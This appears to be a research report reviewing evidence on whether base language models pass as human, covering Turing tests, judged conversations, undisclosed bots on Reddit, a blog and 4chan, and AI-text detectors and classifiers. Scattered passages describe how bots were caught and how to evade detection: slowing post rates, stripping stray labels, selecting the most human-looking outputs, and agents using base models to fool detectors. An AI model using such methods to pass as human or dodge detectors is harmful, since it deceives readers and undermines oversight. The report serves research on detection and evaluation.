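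The conclusion that nobody has published a controlled live test of a modern base model is based on the main Turing tests since 2023 and the model versions they used, not on an exhaustive search. This report could easily have missed a small test on a personal blog or one that a company ran privately.

### What the persona prompt suggests about base models

Without a direct test of base models, the most useful evidence is the effect of the persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18. Much of the prompt instructs the model to be reserved and use slang, the opposite of an assistant's eagerness and polished prose. A base model has not had the training that produces that manner, so it might not need those instructions.

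GPT-4o's result fits this account. With minimal instructions, it did no better than ELIZA, which some judges took for human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Sounding like an assistant can apparently cancel most of the advantage of being able to hold a conversation. Still, ELIZA lost more than three-quarters of its games, so not sounding like an assistant isn't enough to pass as human.

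The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Removing tell-tale habits can account for the rise to 50%, the score of a perfect imitation, but the rest must come from playing a type of person whom judges find more convincing than the average participant. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. A base model could perhaps play the same type, but someone would have to find a transcript prompt that produced it, much as Jones and Bergen had to find their persona.

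Post-training may also help a witness win by teaching it to follow instructions, which is how GPT-4.5 could take on a character, keep to it and deny being a machine. A base model continues the text whether or not the result would convince a judge, so its character may lose interest in the game or cheerfully agree that it is a bot. Post-training could therefore make a model's style less human and still raise its win rate. The existing tests can't separate the two effects, because every witness that benefited from a persona prompt had been post-trained.

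To measure the net effect of post-training, an experiment could put both versions of Llama-3.1-405B in the same three-party game. The post-trained version would get a persona prompt, and the base version would get a transcript prompt that sets up the same character. The experiment would not have to be very large, since about 100 games with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in win rate. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 390 games with each. Jones and Bergen collected 247 five-minute games with the persona-prompted Llama alone.

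## Human judges reading finished conversations and passages

People have judged finished texts by base models since 2020, though no base model is known to have faced a judge who could ask it questions. In the best-known of these tests, judges tried to tell short passages by GPT-3 from passages by people and did no better than guessing. Tests in which judges read finished conversations would be better evidence of how base models would do in a Turing test, but most or all of them used post-trained models.

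### Short passages by GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI ran an early test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The model wrote news articles of about 200 words, and people tried to tell them from real ones. The judges were right about 52% of the time. They were right about 86% of the time with articles from a weakened control model, so they were not clicking at random. The GPT-3 they judged was the base model, since OpenAI had not yet released a post-trained version.

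Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3 with GPT2-XL, the largest version of its predecessor. They specify the 175-billion-parameter Davinci and cite OpenAI's original paper, so they also used the base version of GPT-3.

Both models wrote stories, local news articles and recipes. A base model cannot simply be told to write a recipe, so the researchers showed it three recipes by people, followed by the title and ingredients of a fourth. They supplied a headline and first sentence for each news article, and "Once upon a time" for each story. They cut every text, human or machine, at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words.

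The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each model and type of text, 130 workers rated five passages each on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The researchers reduced the resulting 3,900 ratings to "human" or "machine" to calculate accuracy.

| Type of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
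|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 ratings, enough to put the average judge's true accuracy within about two percentage points of 50%. The judges tended to answer "human". The published figures imply that they gave this answer for about 64% of both GPT-3's passages and those written by people. With GPT-2, the shares were about 52% for the model's passages and 68% for people's. GPT-3 therefore passed with these judges by the demanding standard of being taken for human as often as people were.

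But the judges were unreliable. Two people who read the same passage agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, whether a person or a model had written it. About half of all ratings were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, whichever model was being tested, so the judges did not notice that GPT-3 had made the task harder. Some of the generated news had visible faults, such as a new headline in the middle of an article or a garbled end-of-file marker, although cutting the passages after 100 words may have removed many of these. Clark and colleagues concluded that small batches of ratings by untrained people are a poor way to evaluate modern language models.

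The length of the passages is only part of the explanation. If a model diverged from people by 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality would still allow a perfect judge to be right up to 90% of the time on a hundred-word passage, which is roughly 130 tokens. An accuracy of 50% is evidence about what hurried readers notice, and they may have missed large differences.

### Training the judges

Clark and colleagues then tried training 1,170 new workers to judge the same GPT-3 passages. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group practised on three passages and saw the answer and an explanation after each. The third group did the same with pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-3, that began from the same prompt.

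Accuracy rose a little in all three groups, but only practice with single passages improved it significantly, to 55%. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, none of them significant by itself. The researchers suggest that the examples may have helped most with stories because they corrected a belief that machines can't be creative.

Three practice passages take only a few minutes, so this is weak evidence about what an experienced judge could do. It does suggest that a typical Turing test judge, who gets no more practice than that, would have trouble spotting a 100-word passage from a 2020 base model. Newer base models predict text better, so their short passages are probably at least as hard to spot. The main reason to doubt this is that their training data contain chatbot output, which may have given them habits that readers have learned to recognise.

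### Finished conversations

The most extensive test in which judges only read conversations is part of the six-task study that Zhang and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. The study began as a 2022 preprint by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, which they revised in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers recruited 150 people to exchange text messages with an unseen partner, either another person or a program. A member of the team relayed the messages. Other conversations were between two programs. Every conversation had 24 messages, 12 from each side, on an everyday topic such as films, sport or politics. New participants then read the first 3 to 24 messages of a conversation and labelled each speaker as human or machine.

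In the 2024 version, these judges labelled people as human 66% of the time and machines as machine 47% of the time. Machines therefore passed as human in 53% of cases, 13 percentage points less often than people did, and the judges' average accuracy was about 57%. The averages hide a large difference between kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Speaker | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Either person | 64% |
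| A person and a program | The person | 68% |
| A person and a program | The program | 44% |
| Two programs | Either program | 57% |

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 did best. Judges thought it was human 67% of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, slightly more often than they did for people talking to each other. The figure fell to 49% when it talked to a person. Zhang and colleagues think judges are better at comparing two speakers than at judging one against a general idea of how people write. When a chatbot talks to a person, judges can compare it with a human in the same conversation.

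Selection may have contributed to the gap for some of the other programs. When two copies of GPT-3 talked to each other, they often fell into a loop. In one conversation about books, they told each other more than a dozen times that the Founding Fathers' "dedication to liberty and justice made them great". The team regenerated such conversations and acknowledged that this "biases the results in favor of machines". It did not regenerate GPT-3's conversations with people, including one in which the model kept saying it loved playing all sorts of games. However, the team kept all of BlenderBot's conversations with itself, so selection cannot explain that program's fall from 67% to 49%.

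### The versions of GPT-3 in those conversations

The GPT-3 models in this task, text-davinci-002 and text-curie-001, were not base models; Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for both. BlenderBot 3 was tuned for dialogue, and ChatGPT, which the team added later, is also post-trained. The 66% and 47% are therefore results for post-trained models. ChatGPT-3.5 was slightly easier to detect than BlenderBot but harder than most of the other models.

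In the word-association task, judges saw a cue word and a one-word response. They took responses from "GPT3 (prompt davinci)" for human 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people's responses. It is unclear whether this was a base model. The methods section calls it davinci, which would be a base model, but the study's list of models gives text-davinci-002. GPT-2 was certainly a base model, but the researchers chose its responses by finding the word closest to the cue in its internal representation of its vocabulary, rather than having it generate them in the usual way. In any case, one-word responses are far too short to show much about conversation.

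The researchers ran the conversations in a way that would have suited a real base model very well, and anyone could repeat the experiment with one, changing almost nothing else. They gave GPT-3 a transcript prompt that described two friends who greet each other, talk about a topic and often disagree. The prompt ended with "John: Hi! Alice:", and the software stopped the model when it began to write the other speaker's name.

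The researchers tried DialoGPT, a 2019 Microsoft model whose training was closer to a base model's because it had learned to predict replies in Reddit threads. They left it out because its conversation was too poor. Two copies exchanged thanks and offers of feedback for a few messages, then produced fragments such as "In the kid". DialoGPT was tiny by present standards, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large base model would do.

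### Better judges and newer models

In the 2025 revision of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested several explanations for the judges' poor performance. They added trials with absurd answers, such as a repeated pattern or an exhaustive list. Judges identified the machine answers in these trials more than 75% of the time on average across the six tasks, so most were paying some attention. Telling judges that half of the responses came from people made no significant difference. A practice round with feedback improved their accuracy slightly but not significantly, whereas Clark and colleagues had found a small but significant gain from similar practice with passages.

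A group of 33 people who worked with AI recognised machine responses more often than other judges, but they were no better at recognising people. Judges in the laboratory were also slightly more accurate on conversations than those recruited online. Online workers are therefore probably more likely to mistake a model's conversation for a person's than someone who reads chatbot output every day.

The revision also included conversations of up to 48 messages with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. These newer models imitated people well, though less well in the longest conversations. The software cut their replies to lengths drawn from real human messages. As in the Finnish test, this may have hidden the wordiness typical of assistants.

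### A simple program as the judge

The human judges overlooked information in the same conversations that a simple classifier could use. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older Google language model, to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier called a support vector machine to separate human sentences from machine ones. It correctly labelled 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine sentences. The human judges had identified people equally well but identified only 47% of the machines, although they could read up to 24 messages and the classifier was given only one sentence at a time.

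Human judges and the classifier also differed in which program they found hardest to detect. For people it was BlenderBot, which was the easiest for the classifier. For the classifier it was text-curie-001, whose conversations with itself became noticeably less convincing to people as they got longer. Text-curie-001 evidently wrote individual sentences that resembled human writing but could not keep a conversation going, while BlenderBot conversed well in a recognisable style. A base model might well resemble text-curie-001 in this respect, since pretraining rewards it for matching the statistics of human text, but this is a guess because neither program was a base model.

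The classifier's advantage depended on having seen examples from the program it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on some programs and tested it on another, it did slightly worse than people. It had apparently learned patterns specific to each program more than any general difference between people and machines. In the 2025 revision, a classifier trained on only 16 examples did about as well as human judges who had received feedback on the same number.

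Zhang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT as a judge. It did poorly without an example. After seeing one labelled conversation, it correctly identified 59% of the people and 56% of the machines. Its average accuracy was close to that of the human judges, but it had less of a tendency to call everything human.

### What changes when the judge can ask questions

The same team also ran a live game in which a judge typed questions into a phone app and got separate answers to each one from a person and from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a post-trained model. But here the judges identified the machine every time.

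The game was very small, with 20 people producing 10 conversations that averaged 2.5 questions each. In 3 of the 10, the human was pretending to be an AI, which leaves 7 games of the usual kind. A machine that lost all 7 could still have a true win rate as high as about 41%, so the result shows that the judges did better than guessing, but not that they were almost always right.

The model's personas were also unconvincing. In one prompt, it had to play Mia, an award-winning chef with a commitment to sustainable gastronomy, and keep its answers under 15 words. In a published example with another character, the judge asked both witnesses whether they were familiar with AI. The person wrote "I think so ;)", while the model said it was familiar with artificial intelligence "and its applications in neuroscience and other fields".

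Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why the live judges did so much better. The people and programs in the finished conversations had chatted about set topics without being asked to expose their partner. A live judge could ask about the witness's age or family, where the model's answers tended to sound impersonal, or about technical chemistry, where they showed too much knowledge. The model could also give itself away by refusing to answer a question because it was an AI. The human witnesses typed on phones, and the delays and word limits imposed on the model did not fully reproduce their speed or message length.

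Some of these problems would affect a base model less. Post-training teaches a model to refuse certain requests and identify itself as an AI, so a base model playing a person in a chat would be less likely to do either. It would still know too much chemistry, and a judge could still ask personal questions to test whether its answers were consistent with what it had said before. A judge who reads a finished conversation has little chance to check the model's knowledge or consistency unless the other speaker happens to raise a relevant subject.

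Questioning does not always expose a machine. In a follow-up with 28 participants and 188 trials, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, another post-trained model, and disabled its safeguards. Judges now made mistakes, although they became more accurate as they asked more questions. Extra messages had helped readers of the finished conversations only slightly. The difference probably arises because a live judge can use each message to probe whatever seems suspicious, while a reader gets more of the same small talk. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's live games is further evidence that the perfect score against GPT-3.5-Turbo depended heavily on the model and its prompt.

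### Threads on Reddit

Group discussions may suit a base model better than a private chat, because pretraining data contain many of them. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit threads from December 2023 and had a language model replace every comment. They kept the usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. Judges saw the real and artificial threads side by side and tried to pick the human one.

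The 203 judges who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, so the models' win rates were 34% and 44%. Bouleimen and colleagues describe the models' overall rate of 39% as above the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test", but Turing's figure was a prediction, not a pass mark. Llama came close to passing but fell short, because its 44% is too far below 50% to be due to chance if about half of the choices involved Llama.

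The Llama 3 70B model that beat GPT-4o was probably the post-trained version, so the study is at best uncertain evidence about base models. The name "Llama 3 70B" refers both to a base model and to a family that includes a post-trained version. Bouleimen and colleagues cite the base version's model page, but only for the date when the training data end. They gave the model no example conversations, told it to behave like a Reddit user, and instructed it to write each comment as a reply of roughly a given length to a numbered comment. A base model would often have continued such a prompt with more instructions or with several users' comments at once.

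The result fits the idea that an assistant's manner makes it harder for a model to pass as human. Bouleimen and colleagues predicted before the experiment that Llama would do better because its style is more informal, and the most successful judges mostly said they had relied on style. But Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data as well as post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

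Accuracy was highest with 8 comments and fell back towards chance with 16, so longer threads were not reliably easier to judge, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully. Nearly one in five of the original 251 participants had failed the attention checks, about the same share as Clark and colleagues rejected. Participants who skim but still pass such checks remain in the data and pull accuracy towards 50%.

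Bouleimen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues (2022), in which judges correctly identified GPT-3's forum discussions 59% of the time. The model may have been a base model, but Bouleimen and colleagues don't give the version. Paid workers wrote the comments in the human discussions on request, and people who imitate forum users for money may be easier to confuse with a machine than real forum users.

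## Base models that posted among people unannounced

The judges in the tests described so far knew that a machine might have written what they were reading, but most readers online have no such warning. In at least three documented cases, people posted text from models without assistant training and did not say where it came from. The text appeared on a self-help blog and in a Reddit account's answers to questions, both in 2020, and in posts by a group of bots on the forum 4chan in 2022. Many readers responded as they would to a person. Some became suspicious, often because of the pace of the posts.

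### The Reddit account

In autumn 2020, an account called thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that it posted once a minute for more than a week. It probably did not post at that rate around the clock, since that would come to about 10,000 posts in a week and reporters found only hundreds. According to Gizmodo, its long replies sometimes appeared suspiciously soon, within a minute of the question.

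The replies came from Philosopher AI, an app that generated text with GPT-3. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to get past its captcha, a check meant to keep bots out. The news reports don't specify which version of GPT-3 the app used, but it was very probably the base model, which was still the default at the time.

Some of the replies affected people. When a user asked formerly suicidal Redditors for advice, the account credited its parents and teachers and wrote, "I don't think I would be alive if it wasn't for them." The answer had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt responses when The Next Web reported on it. A base model can easily invent such a past, and few people would challenge it in a thread where strangers share painful experiences.

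Other replies were odder. When asked about a purchase made to keep up with the Joneses, the account began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Gizmodo found many threads in which people talked to the bot without seeming to realise what it was, but also plenty in which users said it was a bot. It therefore fooled some readers for a week, but not all.

The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* traces the discovery to a user asking, "How does this user post so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, looked through the account's posts, thought they resembled GPT-3's writing, and raised this on a forum for GPT-3 users. Another forum user noticed a similarity to Philosopher AI. The replies tended to be six paragraphs long, the app's maximum, and one about the fictional monster Cthulhu twice had the label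 "Phil. AI:" in the middle of the text. Ayfer then confirmed that the posts came from the app.

Judging by the stray labels, the app probably gave GPT-3 a transcript prompt with a speaker called "Phil. AI", and the model sometimes began a new turn for that speaker halfway through an answer. This is a typical base-model fault, and a few lines of software could have removed it. Winston thought the writing was "incredibly good" but the posting rate was faster than a human could manage, so the account might have lasted much longer if the operator had slowed it down.

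### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under the name Adolos in July 2020. Porr wrote the title and introduction of each post, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. A PhD student ran the prompts because Porr had no access to GPT-3. One early post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr revealed the experiment on 3 August 2020 in a post headed "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics". By then, the blog had about 26,000 views and 60 subscribers.

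This was also the base model, and it only had to continue an article that a person had started. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that Porr chose the best of several outputs for each post and edited it very lightly. One of the few corrections was to a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had attributed to Emerson. Porr chose self-help as the subject because GPT-3 was better at emotional language than at "hard logic and rational thinking". The posts therefore show what GPT-3 could do with a human editor and a subject that suited it.

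Only one reader wrote to ask whether GPT-3 was the author. A few commenters on Hacker News guessed that it was, and other users downvoted them. Porr and several news outlets took this as evidence that the blog had passed as human.

TechTalks disputes that reading. Only one of the 22 threads in the Hacker News discussion endorsed the article's points. Most people wrote about their own struggles with productivity, and some argued about the title, which Porr wrote. The 26,000 views count clicks on a link, and many of those readers may have found the article poor and left without commenting. The downvotes are also ambiguous, because users may have wanted to keep a pleasant discussion on topic.

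The discussion still shows that a machine-written article can prompt a long conversation in which hardly anyone asks who wrote it. The Loop's *College kid uses AI to create fake blog* (2020) offers an explanation: "Most people don't look for signs of fakery." By contrast, the people who failed to distinguish GPT-3's short passages from human ones in controlled tests had been asked to try.

The TechTalks article, which examined the posts, described the one on overthinking as repetitive but coherent, much like an amateur's work, and several of the others as clearly worse. In one of those, the narrator described a friend's experience of Marine boot camp and later the narrator's own. A reader might attribute this to careless writing, but a judge in a live test could ask whether the witness had ever been a Marine.

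TechTalks also suspected that Porr had given GPT-3 more help than he admitted on the blog, because one paragraph begins "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another" and GPT-3 had no information about the blog. This is weak evidence, since a model continuing a blog-style introduction could easily produce such a sentence. One commenter suspected instead that Porr had written the popular post alone and credited GPT-3 to see how people would react. TechTalks points out that settling the matter would require Porr's prompts and settings.

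### GPT-4chan

The third case involved far more text and much less human selection. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from a collective of independent researchers. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, says that it is best at generating text from a prompt and that it had not been fine-tuned for the usual applications. Kilcher trained it further on posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Fortune (2022) reports that he used 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years. According to GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan*, he trained the model on the data once, following GPT-J's standard fine-tuning guide.

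This further training had the same aim as pretraining and didn't turn the model into an assistant, so GPT-4chan still counts as a base model here. But it had a big advantage over an ordinary base model because it was specialised for the forum where it would post.

The forum also suited the model. The Next Web reports that Kilcher built the board's thread structure into the system, so the model could take a real discussion as its prompt and write the next post. Because /pol/ users are anonymous, the bots did not need profiles or believable histories.

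Kilcher first released one bot, whose posts carried the flag of the Seychelles because its connection appeared to be there. The bot ran for about 48 hours. For the last 24, nine others ran alongside it, and together they wrote about 15,000 posts. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) gives Kilcher's estimate that this was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

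Users soon noticed that someone from the Seychelles was posting everywhere, but they disagreed about who was behind it. Some suspected a bot, and others suspected the police or undercover officials. Brookings reports that users who thought the poster was a person or a team pointed to its references to itself and to a girlfriend. That was poor evidence, since a model trained on forum posts can easily mention a girlfriend too.

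The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, attributes the bot's discovery to how often it posted. The Next Web says the main clue was instead that many of its replies were blank. Real users also post replies with no text, but usually with a picture attached, and GPT-4chan could only produce text. If the training data left out the pictures, the model would have correctly imitated its data by posting blank replies, even though people on the board rarely do so.

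The flag probably also helped users spot the bot. Kilcher told The Verge that users had wondered why someone from the Seychelles would "make somewhat incoherent statements about themselves" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022). A base model may play a different person in each thread. Users of an anonymous board normally couldn't tell, but the unusual flag let them connect the posts and compare them.

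Users took about two days to work out what was happening, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, or "a few days" according to Vee (2022) in *Automated Trolling*. Kilcher says most users never realised that there were nine other bots. The Verge's report suggests that all of them posted from the Seychelles. If so, users may have attributed their posts to the one visitor they already suspected, which would make this weaker evidence of passing as human than if the nine had seemed to come from other countries.

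GPT-4chan's skill was also very narrow. In the comments on Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, several people said they typed "hi" into the public version and got a rant about immigrants. That would pass for an ordinary post on /pol/, but it would be a strange reply to a judge's greeting in a Turing test.

### The limits of uncontrolled observation

None of the three cases had a control, such as ELIZA in a controlled test, to show whether a much simpler program would also have fooled people. A commenter on Kilcher's announcement recalled a bot on the chat network EFnet that picked out a rare word in someone's message, searched old chat logs for another line containing that word, and posted the line as its reply. By the commenter's account, it convinced dozens of people that it was a real person. The story is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a program doesn't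 need to generate language to convince strangers who aren't expecting a machine.

No one also measured how often readers suspect real people. Vee notes that users of /pol/ regard infiltration by federal agents as a constant threat. Some users there would probably accuse a human who posted heavily from the Seychelles of being a bot or a police officer. Unless GPT-4chan was accused more often than people who posted just as much, the accusations don't show that readers could tell it from a person.

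Nobody asked the readers whether they thought a human had written the posts, either. Readers may have upvoted a post because it was funny, and those who didn't respond may have believed it, not cared or already left. Porr's blog has a further problem, since readers saw only the outputs that Porr had picked. Selection matters less for the bots on Reddit and 4chan, which appear to have posted automatically.

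The three known cases are also an unusual sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Porr and Kilcher admitted what they had done, and thegentlemetre was noticed because it posted too fast. A slower bot whose operator never admitted to it would be missing from the record, even if it was the most convincing. So would any bot that moderators removed after ten bad posts, because no journalist would have written about it.

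The results are also hard to apply to a live test. People spotted the bots on Reddit and 4chan mainly by their pace, which the software in a Turing test can control, but a live judge is looking for a machine. The cases are also old, and both base models and readers have changed since.

According to The Gradient, Kilcher planned to write a paper about the 4chan experiment as a sort of Turing test but dropped the idea. Kilcher kept a log of the bots' exchanges and offered it to researchers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. The difficulty of getting a university to approve such experiments may be one reason the best-known evidence about unsuspecting readers comes from a student's blog and a YouTuber's prank.

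## Classifiers and statistical comparisons

The bots on Reddit and 4chan had no post-trained counterparts, so we can't tell whether people would have spotted them sooner if they had been trained as assistants. In later controlled studies, researchers gave base and post-trained models the same text to continue or the same message to answer, then used programs to measure how closely the output resembled human writing.

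### Commercial detectors

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on text from two small open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

The researchers collected 256 passages by people and 256 by AI from sources such as news, books and scientific abstracts. They cut each passage to its first sentence and had each model write one continuation. The detectors received only the continuation, so a human opening could not raise the score directly. With human-written openings, they gave Llama's continuations these average probabilities of being human:

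| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Post-trained | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap between the two versions was similar with machine-written openings and with Qwen3-8B. Human openings made the continuations look slightly more human, which fits the idea that a model picks up the style of the text it continues. But one sentence of AI prose was not enough to make a base model write like a chatbot.

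Xu and colleagues also trained the post-trained models a little more on ordinary web pages, using only next-token prediction. This restored much of the human-likeness the models had lost in post-training, which suggests that the detectors were reacting mainly to something post-training adds, and less to anything all language models share.

Both detectors were trained on large collections of human and machine text. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero also relies on how surprising a text's words are and how much that surprise varies, while Pangram does not. Because the two work differently but made the same mistake, the result is unlikely to be specific to one product.

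The mistake may be less common now. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, labelled some texts by base models as AI: 7 of 30 by Llama-3-8B, 8 of 30 by OLMo-2-7B and 11 of 30 by Qwen3-8B. It detected texts by larger base models less often. The prompts differed from those Xu and colleagues used, so the update to Pangram may not explain the difference.

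### Classifiers trained to catch one model

Base models did much worse against classifiers trained on their output. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had four base models and five post-trained models, all open, reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. Each model had to write one-sentence replies in the style of a particular user or, on Bluesky, of a group of similar users.

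For each model, the researchers trained a BERT-based classifier to distinguish its replies from an equal number of human messages, then measured the classifier's accuracy on messages it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%. When the models were given only a description of the user, accuracy was at least 85% for every model. The base models from Llama, Mistral and the Swiss project Apertus were the hardest to distinguish from humans.

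Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human by adding one kind of help at a time:

| Help added | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user's interests and style | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's past replies | Fell by about 2–6 points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Fell by a further 2–10 points |
| Extra training on users' replies | Mixed, with some base models easier to catch |

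Examples of someone's writing helped more than a description of it. This is encouraging for transcript prompts, which also work by example. It contrasts with the large effect of persona prompts in Jones and Bergen's live tests, probably because those personas described a way of writing that suited the judges, and a human judge would miss many of the small differences that a classifier can use.

With the best combination for each model, the classifiers still detected the base models about 75–85% of the time. The post-trained models had improved more because they had been easier to detect at first, but base models almost always remained the hardest to detect.

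When each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every post and a second program picked the one that looked most human, the classifier's accuracy typically fell by another 5–10 points, and by more than 15 for Apertus. It stayed above 50% for every model.

The most human-looking candidate was rarely the one closest in meaning to what the user had written. Pagan and colleagues scored similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. On Bluesky, picking the candidate closest in meaning raised the median score from 0.36 to 0.51, but often did little to fool the classifier. Picking the most human-looking candidate lowered the score to 0.32. The two methods chose the same candidate 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

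This trade-off matters a lot to researchers who want to predict what a particular person would say. It matters less in a Turing test, because the judge doesn't know what the person would have said, so any plausible answer will do. It could still hurt a witness if the replies that look most human also tend to go off topic.

Even the best replies differed from people's in average word length, emotional tone and toxicity. The differences were sizable. If a classifier can tell whether a single reply came from a person or a model 80% of the time, Pinsker's inequality implies a divergence of at least 0.72 nats per reply. For a 25-token reply, that is about 0.03 nats per token, three times the figure in the earlier worked example.

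Some of this difference may come from the task. Pagan and colleagues asked the models for one sentence, while real users could write as much as they liked, and word count was one of the more useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers also prompted base models with descriptions and requests, which suit post-trained models better. This may be why the 70-billion-parameter base Llama did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, although larger models usually predict text better.

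### Why the detectors missed what the classifiers found

A commercial detector has to recognise machine text from any source, but most of its machine-written training text probably comes from assistants. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that a detector learns only "what the AI-generated texts in the training data look like". Its accuracy can therefore drop sharply on text from an unfamiliar model. GPTZero and Pangram seem to have learned to recognise the marks of post-training, which text from base models lacks.

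Pagan and colleagues' classifiers had an easier task. Each was trained on text from the model it had to detect, written in response to the same kind of prompt, so it could use any regularity in that model's output. The results are therefore compatible. A base model's text largely lacks the habits of assistant models, but it has other regularities that a classifier can learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues' simple classifier likewise beat human judges only on programs whose output it had been trained on.

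The two studies also set different tasks. Continuing an article is close to what a base model does in pretraining, while answering a stranger in the style of a named user is not. Training a new classifier on the continuations that fooled GPTZero and Pangram would show how much of the gap is due to the detectors and how much to the task.

A human judge is in much the same position as a commercial detector. Many judges have now used chatbots a lot, but few have read a base model's output, and they see no labelled samples from the witness before the game. They would probably look for an assistant's habits and not find them. Unlike a detector, however, they can ask questions.

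### Comparing whole sets of replies

Detection accuracy gives little information about what kind of difference a classifier has found. Kang and colleagues compared human and machine messages in several other ways, using seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version.

The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat (people's chats with AI assistants), MultiWOZ (restaurant bookings and questions about attractions in Cambridge), and DialOp (trip planning). The researchers stopped each conversation just before a person's message and had each model write that message eight times. Base models received the conversation as a plain transcript ending in the next speaker's label, while post-trained models received instructions to continue as the user.

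One of the measures was perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. If a model's probabilities matched people's exactly, its perplexity would be about the same on human messages as on its own. On Reddit, the larger models scored as follows. The last column gives a second measure, MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1:

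| Model | Perplexity on people's comments | Perplexity on its own comments | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

Post-training made both Qwen models much worse at predicting human-written text, and it made their own comments much more predictable. This probably helps explain GPTZero's results, since a detector that measures surprise would easily identify such text. Mistral changed far less, so the size of the effect depends on how the developer does post-training.

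The base models' own comments were clearly less predictable than people's, although Kang and colleagues describe the models' perplexities on the two as nearly equal. On WildChat, the perplexity of the three larger base models was between 1.4 and 2.5 times as high on their own messages as on human ones. These collections are public, so the models may have been pretrained on some of the human messages, which would make people's writing look more predictable than it is.

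MAUVE compares a whole set of machine messages with a whole set of human ones. A program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, then groups similar messages. MAUVE measures how differently the human and machine messages are spread over the groups. A model scores lower if it fails to write some kinds of message that people write, or if it writes kinds that people rarely write, so it can't get a high score by repeating one very human reply. A score near 1 means the two sets are practically indistinguishable by this measure.

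The larger base models scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, while their post-trained versions scored 0.50–0.90. The advantage was less consistent on MultiWOZ and DialOp, where conversations have a practical goal. Base models of all sizes scored only 0.46–0.71 on these two datasets, and the post-trained Qwen2.5 models did slightly better than their base versions on MultiWOZ.
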